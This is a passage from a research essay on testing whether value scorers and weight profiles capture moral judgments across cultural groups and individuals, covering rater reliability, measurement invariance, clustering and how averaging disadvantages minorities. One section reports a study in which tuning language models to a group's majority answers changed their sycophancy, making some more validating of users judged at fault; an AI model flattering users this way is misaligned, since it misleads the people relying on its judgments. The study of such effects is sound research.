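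The choice of roles may also have favored stable valuations. Cohen and colleagues used general categories because specific examples can mean different things in different cultures. They note that a cow is probably worth much more to a Hindu than to a Christian. General categories are sensible for studying shared valuations, but they leave out the cases where a fixed scorer is most likely to fail. The study also measured valuations of people rather than of considerations such as honesty, and each valuation combined score and weight in one number.

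Cohen and colleagues suspect that decision biases also explain other cultural differences in moral choices. Such biases can't easily explain all the differences in the Moral Machine data. Because the website randomized which group a swerve would save, a stronger bias towards staying on course should weaken all the preferences about characters. But countries in the Southern cluster have a stronger preference for the young and a weaker one for humans over pets, so at least one of those differences must have another cause.

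The researchers collected no valuations from British or Chinese participants, so we don't know whether Chinese valuations would have predicted Chinese choices better than American ones did.

### Crossing scores and weights

A decisive experiment would collect scores as well as verdicts from two groups, A and B:

1. Ask members of both groups, in their own languages, which considerations bear on each action. Merge the lists so that neither group's considerations are missing.
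2. Have members of each group rate the relevance and valence of everything on the merged list, and average the ratings into A's scores and B's scores.
3. Collect verdicts from other members of each group. If the same people did both, they might adjust their ratings to justify their verdicts.
4. Fit A's weights to A's verdicts using A's scores, and B's weights to B's verdicts using B's scores.
5. Combine each set of scores with each set of weights, and predict B's verdicts on held-out items.

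The last step extends the swap test from weights to scores. The table gives invented accuracies on contested items.

| Scores | Weights | If only weights differ | If only scores differ | If both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A's | B's | 70% | 30% | 45% |
| B's | A's | 30% | 70% | 45% |
| B's | B's | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the groups differ only in their weights, B's weights predict B's verdicts equally well with either group's scores. If they differ only in their scores, replacing A's weights with B's doesn't improve accuracy, while replacing A's scores with B's recovers all the accuracy lost by using A's. If they differ in both, each replacement alone recovers part of the lost accuracy. If even B's own scores and weights predict B's verdicts poorly, the problem may be the weighted sum itself, and the other three cells are not very informative.

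The tester should also predict A's verdicts. If B's scores predict both groups' verdicts better than A's scores do, B's raters were probably just more careful.

To test the use of fixed scores, the tester also keeps A's scores but fits new weights to B's verdicts. Suppose only the scores differ, as in the fourth column of the table. If the new weights raise accuracy from 30% to 68%, reweighting has corrected nearly all of the mismatch. If they raise it to only 50%, the other 20 points depend on something in B's scores that reweighting A's scores can't reproduce.

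The tester can then replace A's scores with Kaleido's, fit weights to each group's verdicts, and compare the accuracy with that achieved using the group's own scores. If Kaleido's scores are 3 points less accurate for A and 15 points less accurate for B, they fit A's perspective better.

No published study seems to have run this experiment. The closest data come from Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered over 6,000 questions about concrete situations and stated which values should take priority. Their answers to general values questionnaires were only weakly related to these priorities, and similar answers could come from different priorities.

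The dataset would need additions to support the crossed experiment. The experiment has to measure how relevant a value is separately from how much the person cares about it, but a stated priority combines the two. Participants also chose questions they considered important and distinctive in their own culture, so two communities may not have answered the same ones.

### Making the ratings comparable

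Both groups need the same number of raters, because averages of more ratings contain less noise. If ρ is the reliability of one person's ratings, the reliability of an average of n people's ratings is

reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, an average of 30 raters has a reliability of 0.95, and an average of five has 0.77. If A had 30 raters and B had five, A's scores might predict B's verdicts better than B's own scores did, because A's scores were less noisy. To avoid this, the tester can draw equal numbers of raters at random from each group, repeat this many times and average the results. If one group's members disagree more among themselves, that group needs more raters to reach the same reliability.

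Noise of this kind may explain much of the gap NLPositionality found between English-speaking countries and Latin America. The English-speaking group gave about 28 ratings per action, and the Latin American group about one. Noise multiplies a correlation by roughly the square root of the reliability. With ρ = 0.4 again, a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.68 in the first group and 0.44 in the second. Delphi's observed correlations were 0.61 and 0.41, so its verdicts may fit Latin American opinion nearly as well as they fit opinion in English-speaking countries.

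Equal numbers don't guarantee that a valence of −0.4 means the same thing in both groups. Psychologists check this with tests of measurement invariance, which are tests of whether an item measures the same thing in each group. A standard model is

rating = τ_g + λ_g × η + error

where η is the person's underlying view, λ_g is how strongly ratings in group g respond to that view, and τ_g is the rating that a person with a neutral view would give.

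Suppose B's members avoid the ends of the scale and answer −0.4 where A's members, with the same view, answer −0.8. B's λ is then half of A's. Weights fitted to B's own scores will be twice as large to compensate, so combining them with A's scores would count the consideration double. Differences in τ can make the groups seem to disagree about direction when they actually agree. If B's members add 0.2 to every rating, a view of −0.1 becomes a rating of +0.1.

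The test requires several questions about each consideration, such as how honest, how open and how misleading an action is. The tester fits the model once with separate values of λ and τ for each group and once with shared values. If the shared version fits nearly as well, the ratings are comparable. If it fits clearly worse, the tester looks for the questions responsible. Finding them requires a few anchor questions that the tester can assume everyone understands the same way, perhaps about whether an unprovoked assault harms the victim.

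The test can't show why a question works differently in the two groups. "Respect" may have been translated poorly, or B's members may think that correcting a teacher in public is disrespectful. Deleting every such question would make the groups look more alike than they are. Bilingual speakers should therefore compare the wording first, and the tester should keep the question if the wording matches.

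## Checking whether a group has a single weight profile

A regression fitted to a group's verdicts always returns one set of weights, even if no member of the group judges by those weights. Suppose half of a group weights honesty at 2 and a friend's well-being at 0.5, while the other half does the reverse. For the kind lie, which scores −0.72 on honesty and +0.665 on well-being, the logistic formula gives approval rates of 25% in the first half and 73% in the second, or 49% overall. The average profile, with 1.25 on both, predicts 48%, which is close to the group's overall rate but far from the rate in either half.

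A tester needs several verdicts from each person to detect this, because majority verdicts and percentages can't reveal it. A person's answers to two similar lies would match about 50% of the time if every member had the average profile, but they match 61% of the time in the split group. The hierarchical model that Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted to car dilemmas estimates how much members differ, but it assumes a bell curve around the group's mean, so it would describe these two camps as one group with a wide spread. An average can even have the wrong sign for some members. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) found this for 28% of people rating abstract and figurative art.

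### Variation within and between groups

The variation in a weight across everyone in a study has three parts:

total variance = variance between groups + variance between members of a group + variance within one person over time

If the first part is small compared with the second, knowing someone's group reveals little about their weights.

Questionnaires about general values suggest that group membership explains only a small share of the differences between people. In *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture*, which covers 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, language group explained 7% to 17% of the variance in values. For example, one group's average might be one standard deviation above the mean of all the groups' averages, and another's one standard deviation below it. If values follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member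 of the lower one 65% of the time at the 7% figure and 74% at the 17% figure, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of surveys, two of them covering more than 60 countries each, and likewise found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most.

These figures probably understate the differences between groups a little, because random error in a person's answers counts as variation within the group. They also concern values in general, which may not match the weights people use on dilemmas. A profile can still predict a group's majority verdict when the share is small, because an average over thousands of people can be precise even when the people vary widely. But the profile then describes the group's average rather than its typical member.

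Researchers need to ask the same people again to separate the second part from the third. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger of their two studies, models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people.

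On those figures, people differ from each other only slightly more than they differ from themselves across sessions, but the two comparisons used different amounts of data. The models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves drew on only about 60 choices each and so contained more error. When Boerstler and colleagues replaced the real answers with those of a perfectly consistent rule, models from separate sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Estimation error could therefore account for about half of people's apparent disagreement with themselves.

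### Past ratings, value profiles and demographics

In *Value Profiles*, Sorensen and colleagues compared written descriptions of people's values with other information that could help predict a person's ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, wrote each description from the person's past ratings, using phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". The researchers trained only the smaller model that predicted the ratings, so the descriptions stayed in plain language rather than becoming a code shared by the two models.

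Their measure is the drop in log loss on held-out ratings:

information = loss with no facts about the rater − loss with them

If the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50 when the model sees the past ratings, and to 0.53 when it sees only the profile, the profile keeps 70% of the usable information.

Past ratings were the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The profiles kept over 70% of the information in the past ratings on all four large datasets. Demographics, even all combined, generally gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics beat the profiles because party affiliation predicts many political opinions. Profiles and demographics together usually did best, so each contains information that the other lacks.

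ValuePrism, one of the four large datasets, has no human raters. Sorensen and colleagues explain in their notes on data preparation that they treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, which gives about 4,500 "raters". One "rater" might be honesty, and its "ratings" are GPT-4's labels for whether honesty supports or opposes various actions. Success on this dataset shows that a language model can work out which consideration lies behind a set of labels. The evidence about human variation comes from the other three datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech and the toxicity of chatbot conversations rather than moral dilemmas.

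### Clusters against demographic groups

Sorensen and colleagues also looked for better groups than the demographic ones. They took 100 of the written profiles at random and searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings, with each person matched to the profile that fitted them best. They then used some of each new person's ratings to assign that person to one of these clusters, and predicted the rest.

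| Dataset | Raters | Best demographic grouping | Profile clusters that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one poll) | About 10,000 | Ideology | 4 |
| Hate speech | 864 | Religiosity | 4 |
| Chatbot toxicity | 160 | Country | 2 |

Two clusters kept 51% of the usable information for OpinionQA and 60% for chatbot toxicity. With eight clusters, predictions on both were roughly as good as with a separate profile for each person. In the OpinionQA data, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method wasn't given anyone's politics. The toxicity clusters didn't match any demographic category. Those raters were divided by how easily they took offense, which neither country nor any other recorded trait captured.

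The clusters have an advantage over demographic groups because each person's own ratings determine their cluster. Placing a new person in a cluster requires collecting some of their answers first, whereas a demographic label is often already available. The result shows that demographic groups can be the wrong groups to search for shared weights, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

A tester can run the same comparison with weights instead of written profiles:

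1. Fit one profile to everyone, one to each demographic group, a few to clusters, and one to each person, pulled towards the average.
2. Use each profile to predict people's held-out verdicts, and measure the log loss.
3. Work out how much of the improvement from personal profiles the group profiles achieve.

Suppose the loss is 0.60 with one profile for everyone, 0.59 with group profiles, 0.55 with four clusters and 0.54 with personal profiles. The demographic groups then capture a sixth of the improvement that personal profiles give, and the clusters capture five-sixths. Running the swap test one person at a time is also useful. If a group's own profile predicts better than another group's for only 55% of its members, that profile hardly describes them.

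### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer and colleagues analyzed a system that averages the weights of two subgroups whose weights differ. They assumed that members of a subgroup share the same weights, all weight profiles have the same overall size, and the cases are spread evenly in all directions. Under these assumptions, the share of cases on which two profiles disagree equals the angle between them divided by 180°.

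Suppose 70% of a group cares only about honesty and 30% only about well-being. Their profiles are at right angles, so they disagree on half of all cases. The average profile weights honesty at 0.7 and well-being at 0.3. In a dispute, the minority wins only if the difference in well-being is more than 2.33 times (0.7 divided by 0.3) the difference in honesty. That happens in 25.8% of disputes, less than the minority's 30% share of the group.

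The general formula is

minority's share of disputes = angle(average, majority) / angle(minority, majority)

For a minority of 30%, it gives these results:

| Angle between the two profiles | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The shortfall grows with disagreement because opposed weights cancel. At 150°, the minority's profile mostly shortens the average, which doesn't affect any verdict, and does little to change the average's direction.

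The average profile is a poor predictor as well as an unfair compromise. In the right-angle example, the larger subgroup always determines the group's majority verdict, and the average profile mispredicts that verdict in 12.9% of all cases (25.8% of the disputed half). It predicts individual members' verdicts 80% of the time, whereas the larger subgroup's profile would predict them 85% of the time, even though it takes no account of the minority's weights.

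Fitting one regression to every member's choices doesn't avoid this problem, because under the same assumptions the fitted weights point in the same direction as the average. Fitting to majority verdicts would instead recover the larger subgroup's profile. A tester therefore has to decide whether a "group profile" should represent the majority or everyone, since their weights can be quite different. The exact percentages won't carry over to real groups, where considerations aren't spread evenly and subgroups aren't uniform.

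Feffer and colleagues also considered people who know that their answers will set the average and exaggerate to pull it their way. The majority can always report weights that make the average exactly match its own true profile, no matter how the minority answers. Taking the median of each weight instead lets the majority decide every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Using the profile of one randomly chosen member gives the minority proportionate influence, but leaves the decision to chance.

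### Tuning a model to a group's most common answers

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues used a contrast method that trained a model to prefer a group's most common answers and reject every other option, even if 45% of the group had chosen it. The researchers say that this discards disagreement within the group. The political comparison also excluded respondents who leaned towards neither party.

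The tuning had side effects. Zhao and colleagues measured seven kinds of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, on prompts that didn't reveal the user's group. Some prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had decided that the author had. Others were factual questions in which the user doubted a correct answer or suggested a wrong one.

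Tuning to Republicans made all four base models less validating of the authors, and tuning to Democrats made three of the four more validating. The models tuned to Democrats were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Three of the seven measures differed between groups by more than chance would explain. Because the changes went in both directions, a single overall score would have hidden much of them. The average change was twice as large when the researchers ignored direction as when they let opposite changes cancel.

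Some of this may not be flattery. A model that has learned one group's view of family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, and that can look like a change in how readily it sides with the author. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune any models to random groups, so it is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from the groups' opinions and how much from other features of the training data. They trained each version only once, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

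An explicit weighted sum avoids this problem because changing a group's weights doesn't change the underlying language model. Putting the profile into a prompt might not avoid it, since in the same study, just naming the group in the prompt changed the models' behavior on the sycophancy measures.

### Answers that change from day to day

Boerstler and colleagues repeated six pairs of patients in every session. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer over 99% of the time for the three easy pairs, but 86% to 88% for the three controversial ones. Of the 52 participants, 5 never changed an answer. People were less consistent when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals (stability had a correlation of 0.43 with the gap between the totals). This is some evidence for weights, because the weighted sum helped predict where people would be inconsistent.

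A tester who estimates one person's noise ceiling by asking each question twice has to be careful. Someone who gives their usual answer with probability p will repeat their first answer with probability

match rate = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.86, as for the hardest pairs, the match rate is 76%. A model that always predicts the usual answer would be right 86% of the time, so using the match rate as the ceiling would set it ten points too low. The match rate is lower because a single earlier answer is sometimes the unusual one.

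Such wavering affects a group's majority verdict much less. If 60% of a large group usually favor patient A, and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, about 57% will choose A in any session, so the majority verdict stays the same. Wavering therefore barely changes the ceiling for majority verdicts, except on items where the group is almost evenly split.

The ceiling can also fall over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants by how steady their answers and their fitted models were. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady on both than for the 147 who were steady on both. The unsteady people's models also tended to get worse as more questions passed after fitting, a trend that was statistically significant in three of the four sessions tested. A profile fitted and tested on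 the same day will therefore look better than one tested a week later. If one group contains more unsteady people than another, its profile will seem worse for a reason unrelated to the weights. Each group therefore needs its own ceiling, measured over the same interval.

Some changes are systematic. The steady participants relied more and more on their single most important feature as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they were making up their minds. A tester can't tell which from the choices alone, but needs to know in order to decide whether to fit the profile to the early sessions or the late ones.

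### Consistent people without fixed weights

Other people judge consistently but not by a weighted sum. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney-allocation interviews, two participants counted a patient's children only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Another compared years of life gained first, and considered dependents only if the patients were close on that measure. Such rules lower the best accuracy that fixed weights can reach, though not the best accuracy of a model that can learn the rules. They also make averages harder to interpret, since averaging two people who rank the same features in opposite orders produces a compromise that neither uses.

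Even so, when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many of the 20 participants said that adding up weighted features was closest to how they decided. They could say which features mattered more but couldn't give exact weights.

They also had different reasons for caring about the same feature. Most thought that time on the waiting list mattered, some because it indicated urgency, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some because it was fair that whoever had waited longest should go first. Three such people could give waiting time the same weight and still disagree about a patient who had waited for years in fairly good health. A model with one weight per visible feature cannot capture that difference, but a scorer that lists urgency, suffering and fairness separately could.
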